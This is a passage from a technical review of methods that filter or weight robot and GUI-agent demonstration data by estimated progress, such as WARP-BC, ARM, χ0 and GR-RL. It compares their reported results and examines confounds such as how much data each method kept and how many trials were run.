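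SARM needs annotated demonstrations, so Yu and colleagues added 867, totaling 13.9 hours of expert folding, to the 60-second and 90-second sets. Only SARM used the annotations. SCIZOR deletes moments that take longer than usual, while DemInf discards whole recordings whose actions are hard to predict or too uniform.

| Method | Success, cleaner mix | Mean time | Folds per hour | Kept | Success, worse mix | Mean time | Folds per hour | Kept |
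|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 19/20 | 90.5 s | 34.9 | 78.5% | 2/20 | 156.0 s | 1.55 | 66.6% |
| SCIZOR | 19/20 | 98.4 s | 32.4 | 77.9% | 2/20 | 206.2 s | 1.5 | 66.7% |
| DemInf | 19/20 | 89.6 s | 35.2 | 45.6% | 18/20 | 115.8 s | 25.3 | 33.7% |
| WARP-BC | 20/20 | 71.2 s | 50.6 | 45.6% | 20/20 | 80.7 s | 44.6 | 33.7% |

On the cleaner mix, all four methods succeeded almost every time. On the worse mix, DemInf and WARP-BC still worked, but SARM and SCIZOR did no better than plain cloning had done on the 90-second set. The two methods that failed had also kept twice as much data as the two that succeeded, so these results don't by themselves rank the estimators. Yu and colleagues matched the share of data DemInf kept to WARP-BC's but left SARM and SCIZOR at about 67%.

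An ablation of WARP-BC suggests that retention matters a lot. With the same estimator and demonstrations, lowering τ from 1 to 0 made the method keep 97% of the chunks in the 90-second set, and success fell from 19/20 to 3/20. Each chunk's weight was still proportional to its speed, but giving slow chunks less weight wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

The formula for what a weighted policy learns shows why. Suppose 60% of the chunks in some situation are hesitant, with an average speed of 0.3, and 40% are productive, with an average speed of 1.2. Weighting by speed leaves hesitation with a share of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%, while the threshold removes it. A policy that hesitates in more than a quarter of its chunks can easily get stuck, especially if hesitating leads back to the same situation.

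Nobody tested SARM or SCIZOR on the T-shirt data at 34% retention, or WARP-BC at 67%, so we don't know how much of the 18-trial gap comes from the threshold. The right amount to delete varies. SCIZOR worked best with much smaller cuts in its own tests, but the successful filters here deleted about two-thirds of the data.

SARM's retention is also odd given its published weighting rule, which gives zero weight mainly to chunks with a negative gain. If Yu and colleagues used that rule, SARM scored a third of the chunks as setbacks, while WARP-RM gave only 3% a speed of zero or less on nearly the same data. WARP-RM's averaging probably hides some brief setbacks, but it is hard to believe that a third of the chunks in successful recordings of about a minute go backwards. Much of what SARM deleted was probably ordinary folding, which would make its scores unreliable for filtering at any threshold.

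On the worse mix, WARP-BC folded 76% more shirts an hour than DemInf. The two methods kept the same amount of data, so retention can't explain WARP-BC's lead. Part of it may come from giving faster chunks more weight, which DemInf doesn't do. On the 90-second set, the full WARP-BC method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and made 27.4 folds an hour, compared with 16 of 20 and 18.0 when all the chunks it kept had equal weight.

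### Equal retention in simulation

A simulated task removes both differences. Yu and colleagues used 2,438 demonstrations of putting plastic bottles in a bin, set each filter to keep 31.5% of the chunks, and weighted the kept chunks equally. They tested each policy in the same 512 scenes, with about 60 seconds per scene to place six bottles. WARP-BC placed 290 bottles an hour, DemInf 271, and plain cloning on all the data 237.

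DemInf therefore achieved about two-thirds of WARP-BC's improvement without estimating progress. SCIZOR, which had failed on the T-shirts, did about as well as DemInf when it kept the same share of the data. WARP-RM still chose better chunks, but its lead over DemInf shrank from 76% to 7%. Because the tasks differ, the simulation can't establish what happened with the T-shirts, but it suggests that SCIZOR's 2/20 is more likely due to a badly placed threshold than a useless score.

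Plain cloning may have been at a slight disadvantage. Every policy trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 chunks, which covered the filtered data about 1.6 times but only about half of the full dataset.

### When success rate and speed disagree

Completion times show the benefit of the weights more clearly than success rates do. On the 60-second set, both policies succeeded every time, but the weighted one finished in 64 seconds and the unweighted one in 114. On the worse mix, DemInf succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and WARP-BC in all 20, a difference that could easily be chance. But DemInf took 116 seconds and WARP-BC took 81, a difference that matters in practice when folding shirts.

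A time limit can have the opposite effect and turn a moderate difference in speed into a large difference in success. In a separate comparison on 256 simulated bottle scenes, WARP-BC placed 1,326 of 1,536 bottles, 10% more than the 1,205 placed by plain cloning. But WARP-BC placed all six bottles in 53.9% of the scenes, compared with 30.5% for plain cloning. The mean time per bottle was 8.3 seconds with WARP-BC and 10.0 with plain cloning. At 10 seconds each, six bottles take the whole minute, so a small delay makes the trial fail.

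Gains were larger on the real robot, in a similar task with four bottles and a 90-second limit. Over 20 trials, WARP-BC placed 74 of 80 bottles, compared with 59 for plain cloning, and reduced the mean time per bottle from 15.9 to 11.3 seconds.

The 240-second limit on T-shirts also makes plain cloning's 2/20 hard to interpret. The two successful folds took 199 seconds on average, so some of the 18 failures may have been slow folds that would have finished with more time. Others were probably stuck for good, since the policies kept repeating adjustments. Longer trials would have separated the two, and the difference matters because a policy that is merely slow may still have skills that a filter for speed removes.

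### Recoveries that look like lost progress

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe tasks in which the slower policy is better. They let a policy attempt a task and had a person take over when it was about to fail. The person first moved the robot back to a familiar earlier state (a "recovery") and then completed the subtask from there (a "correction"), after which the trial ended. The researchers used plain cloning to train on these segments, full demonstrations and the policy's own successful trials.

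The recovery part makes no progress and often undoes some, but it helps because going back is usually easier than getting a difficult step right. If each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always go back, it will succeed within three attempts 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time.

On a shirt-hanging task, the resulting policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after 5 hours of data collection. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. Hu and colleagues' policy also outperformed one trained with HG-DAgger, a standard takeover method, in which people mostly continued the task from where the policy had left it. In a simulated assembly task, their policy's successful trials were longer than those of the other methods because they contained recoveries. On the real tasks, the success rate rose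 with the number of recoveries in the successful trials.

WARP-BC would delete most of these recoveries. A hand that moves back from a shirt collar to try again looks much like a reversed video of a hand approaching it, and WARP-RM learned from reversed video to assign such motion a negative speed. The second attempt can pass the threshold if it is fast, but the policy cannot reach it without the retreat. Recoveries are also rare. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID and found at least one recovery in only 3.68% of those recordings, so a filter that deletes recoveries may leave few examples.

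Yu and colleagues acknowledge that slow demonstrations often contain valuable recoveries, but none of their ablations keeps recoveries while deleting the other slow chunks. Their results do show that a policy can learn to fold T-shirts from data with relatively few recoveries, since plain cloning on the 60-second set succeeded in all 20 trials. One likely reason is that a dropped shirt returns to the crumpled state where every demonstration starts, so the robot can recover with ordinary forward actions. Those actions would not fix a jammed plug, which the robot has to pull out first.

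The scoring rules also excluded some failures that require a recovery. If the robot knocked over the bottle bin, or grabbed the clothes bin instead of a shirt in the first ten seconds, Yu and colleagues reset and repeated the trial, whatever the method, because the demonstrations contain no recovery from a mistake with the bin. They also note that WARP-BC can learn only behaviors in its training data, which after filtering is the retained third.

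A score can give recoveries proper credit if it measures the work remaining from the robot's current state. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph of recorded states, much like PRIME's. The graph includes failed trials and human takeovers, and the method, GR-BC, counts the time steps on the shortest recorded route to success.

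Suppose a peg is 60 steps from success when it jams. The only recorded way out is to pull it free, which takes 30 steps and returns it to 60 steps from success, so the jammed state is 90 steps from success. Jamming the peg therefore gets a negative gain, and pulling it out gets a positive one. An estimator that scores a half-inserted peg as further along than a free one would reverse these signs.

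GR-BC gives zero weight to chunks that make no progress or lose too much progress partway through. The more progress any other chunk makes, the more weight it gets. On a task of inserting a part into a socket, only 25% of the chunks got zero weight. Chunks from just before a human takeover, when the policy was usually going wrong, averaged 42% of the normal weight. When Li and colleagues removed the links between similar states in different recordings, failed trials had no route to success. The share of chunks with zero weight rose to 62.3%, and chunks from just before a takeover no longer got less weight than normal ones.

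Li and colleagues also marked 100 moments in successful recordings where the robot lost progress. Their graph showed a drop at 92 of these moments, compared with 69 for Robometer, 48 for SARM and none for ReWiND. In a second test with 30 failed recordings, the graph identified all 30 as failures, SARM 14 and ReWiND only 1. The graph may have scored perfectly partly because it is built using the known outcomes of its recordings. The first test is a fairer comparison because all the marked moments come from successful recordings.

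Across four precise tasks, including inserting a graphics card and tightening small screws, GR-BC reached a 91% success rate after a few rounds of training and ended with a higher rate than RA-BC with a learned progress model. The robot made new attempts between rounds, with people taking over when needed, so the graph kept gaining examples of the policy's mistakes and of recoveries from them. A fixed set of demonstrations would contain only the operators' mistakes. Like PRIME's graph, this one can contain false links between states that look alike, and these links can penalize a recovery that should receive credit.

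## ARM and χ0: predicting the gain directly

Most of the learned estimators so far score each moment of a recording separately and then subtract one score from another to get the gain. If the scores are even slightly noisy, the difference can be mostly noise. χ0 and ARM, two projects from 2026, train their estimators to predict the difference directly.

### How small errors reverse a gain

Suppose that each estimate of progress has an error with variance s², and that the errors at the start and end of a chunk have correlation r. The error in the gain is the difference between the two, so its variance is

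s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

In a task that takes 100 seconds, a typical one-second chunk has a gain of 0.01. Suppose true progress rises from 0.40 to 0.41, but the estimator outputs 0.43 and then 0.42. Both estimates are within 0.03 of the true values, and a plot of the whole curve would look accurate. But the estimated gain is −0.01 instead of +0.01, so a filter with a threshold at zero discards the chunk.

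How often this happens depends heavily on r. The table assumes normally distributed errors with s = 0.05 and a true gain of 0.01.

| Correlation r | Typical error in the gain | Productive chunks with a negative score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | almost none |

Suppose 60% of a dataset's chunks are productive and the other 40% are stalled, meaning their true gain is exactly zero. With r = 0.9, a threshold at zero keeps 67% of the productive chunks and half of the stalled ones. This deletes 40% of the data, but stalled chunks still make up 33% of what remains.

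Frames a second apart look alike, so their errors are usually correlated, but a correlation of 0.9 isn't enough. Training an estimator on progress labels doesn't directly optimize for a high correlation, because the loss measures only s². Two estimators with the same mean squared error can therefore produce gains of very different quality. Training an estimator to predict the gain instead penalizes the error that affects the weights.

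### χ0: comparing two images

*χ0* (Yu, Sima and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system for folding and hanging clothes with two-armed robots. Its estimator, Stage Advantage, takes images from two moments of a recording, along with the current stage of the task, and predicts how much progress was made between the two moments. The stage matters because cloth can look similar at different points in the task.

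In χ0, as in SARM, people mark where each stage begins and ends, and the progress label rises evenly within a stage. But χ0 gives every stage an equal share of the progress scale, whatever its usual length. The training target for two frames is the difference between their labels. For scoring, the second frame comes 50 frames after the first, or 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. The T-shirt recordings last 30 seconds on average, so the average gain between the two frames is about 0.055. Noise is a smaller problem for gains of this size than in the 100-second example.

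Yu, Sima and colleagues rank the chunks by predicted gain and label the top 30% positive and the rest negative. They add the label to the policy's instruction, as in RECAP, the method used to train π*0.6. They call their method advantage-weighted behavior cloning, but in this report's terms it is advantage conditioning.

The equal stage widths can undo part of the benefit. Suppose flattening a shirt takes 20 seconds and folding it takes 10. Each stage covers half of the progress scale, so a second of folding gains 0.05 and a second of flattening gains 0.025. Folding makes up a third of the data, so a single cutoff at the top 30% could give nearly every positive label to folding, even though the policy failed most often at flattening. According to *Stage Advantage Pipeline*, the documentation for χ0's code, the program can set a separate cutoff for each stage but uses one for the whole dataset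 by default.

The code also computes two kinds of gain. It predicts the first directly. For the second, it compares each of the two moments with the first frame of the recording and subtracts one result from the other. The labeling program uses the second by default, so it reintroduces the subtraction that direct prediction avoids.

### What stage advantage added to χ0

χ0 has two other main parts. One averages the weights of four policies trained on different subsets of the data. The other changes the data and the robot's control: it adds demonstrations that start from failures, creates mirrored and sped-up recordings, and smooths the transitions between action chunks.

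Yu, Sima and colleagues tested three tasks, with 10 trials for each of three garment types. The robots had to flatten and fold a T-shirt; take a shirt from a basket and fold it or hand it over, depending on its type; and hang a collared shirt on a rack. Each task had about 20 hours of demonstrations. The complete system's success rate was nearly 3.5 times that of π0.5 alone.

The estimator does not account for most of that figure. When the team added the parts separately on the T-shirt task, stage advantage raised the number of shirts folded per hour the most. The largest gains in success rate came from the data and control changes, though the robot also retried more often.

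A separate ablation changed only how the team computed the gains. HKU MMLab's *χ0* (2025), the project's blog post, names the three versions:

- "Value-diff" scores single moments and subtracts, as in RECAP.
- "Direct" predicts the gain from a pair of moments.
- "Direct+Stage" also uses the current stage.

On the folding and sorting tasks, Direct+Stage gave smoother gains and a better policy than Value-diff. On the hanging task, Direct+Stage also gave smoother gains, but adding the stage input made the policy worse. Direct prediction without stages still beat Value-diff there. Yu, Sima and colleagues suspect that π0.5 had too little prior experience of hanging clothes to benefit. They also describe hanging as a task without stages, although they had annotated three stages for it.

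The hanging result is a reminder that smooth predictions aren't necessarily accurate. One of the measures Yu, Sima and colleagues use is the average squared change between neighboring predictions, and an estimator that gave every chunk the same gain would score perfectly on it. Training on the labels also encourages equal gains, because the labels rise steadily with time within a stage. Yu, Sima and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an estimator that doesn't assume steady progress.

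They also found that demonstration quality alone could move a policy's success rate between 20% and 60%. Some algorithms that helped a lot with poor data made no difference with good data, so the benefit of better gains on one dataset may not carry over to a cleaner one.

### Pairwise estimates with three models

*STEAM*, a guide to a method in RLinf's robot-learning software, offers a second comparison between pairwise estimates and RECAP. STEAM learns from expert demonstrations to predict how far apart two frames are in time and which comes first. It adjusts the prediction target for the length of the recording, so that faster demonstrations get higher scores. The guide's example trains three such models and uses the lowest of their scores.

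STEAM and RECAP then train the policy in the same way. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Plain cloning | RECAP | STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 33.3% | 55.6% | 92.3% |
| Checking out bags of chips | 39.5% | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| Pick-and-place | 63.8% | 53.8% | 80% |
| Restocking cola | 52% | 52.9% | 75% |

On pick-and-place, RECAP did worse than plain cloning while STEAM did much better, so the choice of estimator may have determined whether the labels helped or hurt. However, RLinf developed STEAM and gives no trial counts. The results also don't separate the effect of comparing pairs from the effect of using three models.

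Taking the lowest of the three models' scores guards against one model overrating a bad action, but it also penalizes unfamiliar actions. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum is on average 0.85σ too low. Expert demonstrations contain few recoveries, so the models' scores probably vary more for them, and a good recovery then loses more of its score than a routine movement.

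### ARM: three labels in place of a number

STEAM and χ0 both still learn from elapsed time. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, published in April, replace it with human judgment. An annotator watches short segments of a recording and gives each one of three labels:

- +1 if the robot is making progress toward the goal
- 0 if it is waiting or achieving nothing substantial
- −1 if it moves away from the goal, makes an error or fails.

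The estimator, Advantage Reward Modeling (ARM), adapts the network from SARM. Its inputs are five frames, one second apart, the robot's joint positions, and the instruction. A transformer relates the frames to one another and predicts the label for each interval between them. A second output estimates whether the task is complete.

Labeling for ARM takes fairly little time. In a study with five annotators, one person labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking the subtask boundaries that SARM requires. That is just under two minutes per sample. If each sample is one recording, labeling the project's 972 recordings would take about 31 hours instead of 78. Once ARM has learned from an initial set of human labels, it can label more than 2,000 samples in eight hours on one GPU. Mao and colleagues say that annotators agree closely, but they give no agreement figure.

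ARM then adds up the predicted labels to rebuild a progress curve that ends at 1. In one published example, progress falls from 86.15% to 84.62% during a second labeled −1. These values are 56/65 and 55/65, which suggests that each label in that recording moves the curve by 1/65.

This construction largely solves the subtraction problem. A wrong label early in the recording shifts the rest of the curve, but it shifts the start and end of every later chunk by the same amount, so the error cancels out. The gain over a chunk depends only on the labels inside it and on the overall scale. However, the labels don't measure how much progress was made, so a second of fast folding counts the same as a second of slow folding.

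### From labels to weights

Mao and colleagues correct each gain for the length of the recording. If P is the rebuilt progress, H the length of the action chunk, L the length of this recording and L̄ the average length, the corrected gain is

G = (P at time t+H − P at time t) × L/L̄.

Their recordings last 74 seconds on average. In a 148-second recording with steady progress, each second raises the curve by 1/148, or 0.0068. Multiplying by 148/74 gives 0.0135, the same as one second of steady progress in a 74-second recording. Without the correction, productive actions would count less just because they came from a long recording.

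ARM computes weights with the ramp from RA-BC, SARM's training method. The weight rises from 0 when the gain is two standard deviations below the mean to 1 when it is two above. ARM takes the mean and standard deviation from each training batch. The settings in the appendix also include fixed cutoffs like RA-BC's. The weight is 1 if G is above 0.01 and 0 if G is zero or negative.

These cutoffs greatly change the rule. Suppose 80% of one-second chunks are progressing, 15% are stagnant and 5% are regressing, with corrected gains of 0.0135, 0 and −0.0135.

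| Label | Weight from the formula alone | Weight with the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Progressing | 0.62 | 1 |
| Stagnant | 0.15 | 0 |
| Regressing | 0 | 0 |

A chunk in the experiments has 32 actions, or just over a second if the robot performs 30 per second. At that rate, ARM's weighting is close to a filter that keeps the chunks labeled as progress and deletes the rest. The length correction then matters mainly for recordings with more than 100 seconds of progress, whose productive chunks would otherwise fall below the cutoff of 0.01 and lose some of their weight. Mao and colleagues kept slow recordings because they contain useful recoveries.

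### The towel-folding result

In the test task, a two-armed robot had to pull exactly one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box within 120 seconds. The 972 recordings, about 20 hours in total, included 163 in which people corrected errors. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.5 on this data in four ways.

| Estimator and training rule | Success | Folds per hour | Folding precision (0–5) |
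|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| SARM with RA-BC | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
| ARM with RA-BC | 92.3% | not reported | not reported |
| ARM with the length correction | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

Mao and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran, but the percentages imply a minimum. If each trial was a pass or a fail, a rate that rounds to 99.4% requires at least 154 trials, 78.5% at least 65, and 62.1% at least 29. Even with these minimums, the full ARM method's lead over both SARM and plain cloning is far too large to be due to chance.

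The smaller improvements are less certain. With the minimum numbers of trials, SARM's lead over plain cloning is about 1.6 times its standard error. A rate of 92.3% could mean 12 successes in 13 trials, in which case the improvement to 99.4% could easily be luck.

With the full ARM method, the robot completed more folds per hour mostly because it failed less often. If the hourly figures count only successes, it made about 29 attempts an hour with plain cloning and 32 with ARM, an increase of 11%. WARP-BC, by contrast, nearly halved the folding time for T-shirts on the cleanest dataset.

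The policies shared the same base model and recordings, so the comparison between SARM and ARM is fairly well controlled on the policy side. But the two methods differ in both the labels and the estimator's network, and either could have contributed to the rise from 78.5% to 92.3%. Mao and colleagues credit the labels, and they may be right, but they didn't train SARM's original network on three-way labels or ARM's network on subtask labels.

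Their direct comparison of the two estimators has a similar weakness. On 50 recordings, ARM's mean squared error was 0.0014 and SARM's was 0.0059. However, the reference curve came from three-way labels, according to *ARM*, the project page of LimX Dynamics, the robotics company behind the method. SARM had learned to predict a different kind of curve, so part of its error comes from the choice of labels.

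According to the paper's list of contributions, Yiming Mao designed the core algorithms and also ran all of the robot experiments, and a colleague helped reproduce the competing methods. The paper doesn't mention blind testing, which would have been useful because deciding whether a towel is neatly folded takes judgment.

### What annotators count as progress

Human labels avoid the error of treating every second as progress. A person can see that an operator is waiting, or that a fold has come undone, without knowing how long the task usually takes. But the weights depend on what the annotators count as progress.

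An example from Mao and colleagues shows the risk. Late in one recording, the robot adjusts the edge of the towel to prepare for the final fold. They describe this adjustment as necessary, but it temporarily takes the towel further from its final shape, so the reference curve falls. ARM correctly predicts the label −1, and the published cutoffs give no weight to a chunk with a negative gain. A more accurate estimator would therefore discard useful actions like this one more reliably.

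Close agreement between annotators could make this worse. Suppose that in some situation, operators adjust the towel in 40% of recordings and continue folding in the rest. If every annotator labels the adjustment as regressing, its weight is zero and the policy never learns it. If half of them label it as progress, its average weight is 0.5 and the policy still makes the adjustment 25% of the time. Automatic labeling would spread a shared mistake from the first annotated recordings to all the others. Testing ARM against more labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions would match them.

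The policy still folded almost every towel, so these deletions did little visible harm. A jammed plug would be a harder test, because the robot has to pull the plug away from its goal before it can succeed. An annotator who has watched the whole recording knows that pulling back worked and could label it as progress, but ARM's instructions count moving away from the goal as regressing.

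## GR-RL: filtering with a critic trained on failures

ARM depends on people to judge whether each segment moved the task forward. In December 2025, ByteDance's robotics team had already tried basing this judgment on whether the attempt went on to succeed. In *GR-RL*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, which predicts future reward, on successful and failed attempts at lacing a shoe. They deleted the recorded actions during which the critic's prediction fell sharply and trained the robot to imitate the rest. Its success rate rose from 45.7% to 61.6%, and two further steps unrelated to filtering raised it to 83.3%.

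### Lacing a shoe

The robot has two arms and three cameras. It has to pick up the correct end of the lace, thread it through the correct eyelet, pass it to the other gripper, pull it tight and put it on the table. The lace changes shape whenever something touches it, and threading requires millimeter precision.

Even experienced operators can't do this cleanly by remote control. The lace misses the eyelet or slips out of the gripper, or the operator grips it too far from the tip and has to let go. Operators keep trying until it works, so most recordings end in success. Discarding every recording that contains a mistake would probably leave very little data.

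### Making failures out of successes

The critic needs examples of failure to learn to recognize mistakes, but the dataset had few. Annotators marked the frames where an operator started a retry. For each mark, a program copied the recording from the start up to that frame and labeled the copy a failure. A successful recording with three retries thus yields one success and three failures, without extra time on the robot.

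The reward depends only on the outcome. For a recording of T steps and action chunks of k steps, it is

r = γ^(T−t) for the last k steps of a success, and 0 everywhere else,

where the discount γ is a number slightly below 1. To work out what this implies for earlier moments, the critic uses temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988. It corrects each estimate using the estimate that follows it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the basic rule as

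V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α·[ r_{t+1} + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ],

where s_t is the state at step t and α is the size of the correction. Over many updates, the reward at the end of a recording raises the values of the states that lead to it. The simpler alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, labels every state with the outcome of its own recording, which makes the labels noisier.

GR-RL uses TD3+BC to train a critic that scores an action together with the state. To estimate the value of the next step, the method assumes that a learned policy acts from then on, and a cloning term keeps that policy close to the recorded actions. The critic is distributional, meaning that it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values between 0 and 1. The mean of that distribution is the progress estimate. When Li, Ma and colleagues tried a critic that output a single unbounded number, it overestimated badly, especially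 early in a recording, far from the reward.

A small calculation shows how the cut copies produce a drop in value. We ignore the discount and assume that an approach to the eyelet has a value of 0.8. After a miss, the operator retries with another approach, so the value right after the mark is also 0.8. The moment just before the mark appears twice in the training data. It leads to 0.8 in the full recording and to failure, with a value of 0, in the cut copy, so its estimated value settles near the average, 0.4. The assumed value of 0.8 for an approach is consistent with this if one approach in five, counting the copies, leads to such a miss and the others lead to a threaded lace worth 0.9, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8. The value therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at the miss and returns to 0.8 when the retry begins.

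### Which transitions the filter removes

Write ρ_t for the critic's mean value at step t. A training sample consists of the observation at t and the chunk of k actions that follows. GR-RL deletes the sample if

the value drops by more than a threshold δ within the sequence ρ_t, …, ρ_{t+k}.

All the remaining samples count equally in ordinary behavior cloning.

GR-RL's filter differs from a threshold on the progress gain because it checks for drops within a chunk. Suppose the values within a chunk are 0.60, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.63. The gain from start to end is +0.03, so a filter that deletes negative gains would keep the chunk. With δ = 0.1, GR-RL deletes it because the value drops by 0.17 in the middle.

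The rule also deletes some good actions. A new sample starts at every step, so one sudden drop removes about k overlapping samples. If a chunk has 30 steps and the value drops at step 500, the rule removes every sample that starts at steps 470 to 499, and the earliest of these are almost entirely normal approach. The policy can still learn the approach from the recordings in which the lace went in.

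GR-RL's filter mainly removes mistakes and leaves most hesitation in the data. Li, Ma and colleagues describe it as keeping only transitions that contribute to progress, but it removes data where the value drops, and the value stays flat when an operator holds the lace still in front of the eyelet. SCIZOR and WARP-BC, by contrast, mainly remove slow data. The GR-RL paper gives neither δ nor the share of data that remained, so we don't know how much the filter removed. This gap is significant because the share of data kept seems, by itself, to have made a large difference in the T-shirt experiments.

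### Credit for letting go

In one plotted recording, the robot deliberately puts the lace down to get a better grip, and the critic's value jumps. An estimator that measures how close the lace is to the eyelet would score the same action as a setback, and filtering by that score can keep the policy from learning to regrasp.

Temporal-difference learning can value letting go correctly because it bases that value on what follows. If holding the lace far from its tip usually leads to a marked retry, that grip gets a low value. A lace lying free on the shoe gets a higher value because it looks like the early part of many recordings that went well. Letting go therefore moves the robot to a higher-value state. The critic can learn this even if few operators ever let go, since it can learn the two values from different recordings. PRIME and GR-BC combine recordings for the same purpose by linking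 similar states in a graph.

The result depends on where the annotators put the mark. If the mark comes just before the gripper opens, the failed copy ends with the bad grip, and the critic credits the release. If the mark comes a second late, the failed copy ends with the gripper opening, so the critic assigns that action a lower value and the filter may delete the action that fixed the problem. Qin and colleagues, who also use retry marks, mark only the start of the correction because annotators tend to disagree about where a whole retry begins and ends.

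Labels based on elapsed time can't represent any of this, because they keep rising through a miss. For comparison, Li, Ma and colleagues trained a regression model on t/T. In their plots, its predictions rose too smoothly, didn't register failures in which the lace was only millimeters from success, and stayed almost flat during the regrasp.

However, GR-RL compared the two estimators only on plotted examples and never trained a policy on data filtered with the regression model. The critic also had an advantage because it was trained on the retry marks and the failures, while the regression model was trained only on successful recordings. So the plots don't show whether temporal-difference learning helped or whether any model would have done well with the same marks.

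Qin and colleagues provide some evidence that the marks themselves help, since their estimator learns by comparing pairs of moments around each retry, without temporal-difference learning. Under the same weighting rule, actions that people had identified as bad received an average weight of 0.11 with this estimator and 0.54 with an ordinary progress estimator. The marks helped less when Qin and colleagues used them to write a dip into the progress labels around each retry. The estimator trained on those labels scored the earlier state above the retry in only 49% of cases, compared with 74% for the version trained on pairs.

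### Success at each stage

GR-RL started with GR-3, ByteDance's general vision-language-action model, trained on all the lacing demonstrations with plain behavior cloning. The team then added one step at a time.

| Training | Success | Change in points | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all data | 45.7% | | |
| Cloning on filtered data | 61.6% | +15.9 | 29% |
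| Filtered data plus mirrored copies | 72.7% | +11.1 | 29% |
| Online reinforcement learning added | 83.3% | +10.6 | 39% |

ByteDance Seed's announcement of *GR-RL* (2025) leads with the increase from 45.7% to 83.3%, but filtering accounts for less than half of it. The mirrored copies of demonstrations swap left and right in the images, actions and instruction, so a demonstration with one arm also helps train the other.

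Li, Ma and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran. If each trial was a pass or a fail, a rate of 45.7% requires at least 35 trials and a rate of 61.6% at least 73. With those minimums, the improvement from filtering is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be luck. With 100 trials per policy, it would be 2.3 times. The team also didn't compare filtering with deleting the same amount of data at random, a test that SCIZOR's developers did run.

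The breakdown by subtask fits the idea that the filter removed mistakes. Filtering reduced failures mainly during threading, where a miss of a few millimeters forces a retry. Mirroring helped a little in every subtask.

### What practice on the robot corrected

The policy trained on the filtered and mirrored data still failed in 27.3% of trials. One likely cause is that the robot doesn't execute the policy's actions exactly as predicted, because its control software first smooths them and limits sudden changes in acceleration. The resulting shift would hardly matter when putting a doll in a box, but it can make a lace miss an eyelet. Filtering can't correct this shift because it isn't in the recordings. Even if every action left in the dataset is right, the robot will execute a slightly different one.

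Practice exposes the problem because the reward then depends on the actions the robot actually performs. Random changes to the wrist position almost never thread a lace, so GR-RL instead searched over the random noise that its policy turns into an action chunk. A small additional network learned to choose noise that leads to actions the critic scores highly, and a penalty kept the chosen noise close to the noise used to train the policy.

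The critic was good enough to filter human demonstrations, but it evidently also needed correcting before it could guide the policy through its own attempts. Before practice began, the team collected 673 rollouts with the offline policy and continued training the critic on them. They left the operators' recordings out of the practice data because those don't show how the robot behaves with smoothed actions.

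Practice took about 150 attempts, according to ByteDance Seed, and the team updated the networks after every 12. The success rate over the latest 24 attempts fell at first, then rose above 90%. The version they chose for testing scored 83.3%. As with filtering, most of the improvement was in threading. No experiment separates the effects of the smoothed actions, the corrected critic and the additional data, so the 10.6-point improvement can't be divided among them. Li, Ma and colleagues report that the policy's behavior could drift and become unstable during practice.

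This kind of practice would not repair every filtering error, because the added network selects among actions that the cloned policy can already produce. If the filter had removed every example of letting go, the cloned policy would rarely have produced that action for the network to select. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the finished robot tries again after a miss, straightens a crooked shoe before threading, and puts the lace down to grip it closer to the tip.

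### Filtering recorded phone and browser steps

Agents that operate phones and browsers also learn from recordings with mistakes in them. Their most common training method, according to *PRO-CUA* (2026), is to clone filtered recordings, and such filters usually keep or discard whole attempts. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) filters single steps on Android phones. It keeps a step if its estimated advantage, computed from the final outcome and a learned value function, exceeds 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. With about 1,500 recorded attempts and no new trials, DigiRL succeeded on 62.8% of one set of test tasks, compared with 50.7% for cloning all the successful attempts. The two methods tied at 45.8% on the other test set, and DigiRL did worse on both sets of training tasks. Over all four sets, DigiRL averaged 48.7% and cloning 48.2%, so offline filtering by value added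 almost nothing. When both methods could also collect new attempts, DigiRL averaged 67.7% and cloning 56.6%.

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used temporal-difference learning, as GR-RL does, to train a critic on recorded phone steps. Weighting the recorded actions by advantage gave 19.4% success on shopping tasks, below the 25.0% of the policy that had collected the data. Sampling 16 new actions for each recorded screen and cloning the one the critic rated highest gave 58.0%, but only 37.5% when the critic was trained on Monte Carlo returns. The researchers suggest that weighting is too conservative, but by their own measure the weighted policy had moved almost as far from the data as the policy trained on the sampled actions. The recordings may have contained too few good actions for even an accurate critic to select.

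Later work with learned values has also favored new actions on recorded screens. *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huzhang and colleagues, 2026) raised success on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 68.7% to 78.8% this way. Filtering out screens where all the candidate actions had similar values added 3.1 points. The clearest gain from filtering recorded steps comes from using a general model as a grader, with no value function. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to score each step of successful browser recordings from 0 to 10 and trained only on steps that scored above 5. This cut the data from 97,000 steps to 46,000 and raised success on WebVoyager from 29.9% to 39.6%. The rejected steps stayed in the history that the agent sees, so it could still learn what to do after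 a mistake without learning to make it.

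## RECAP: keeping all the data and labelling it good or bad

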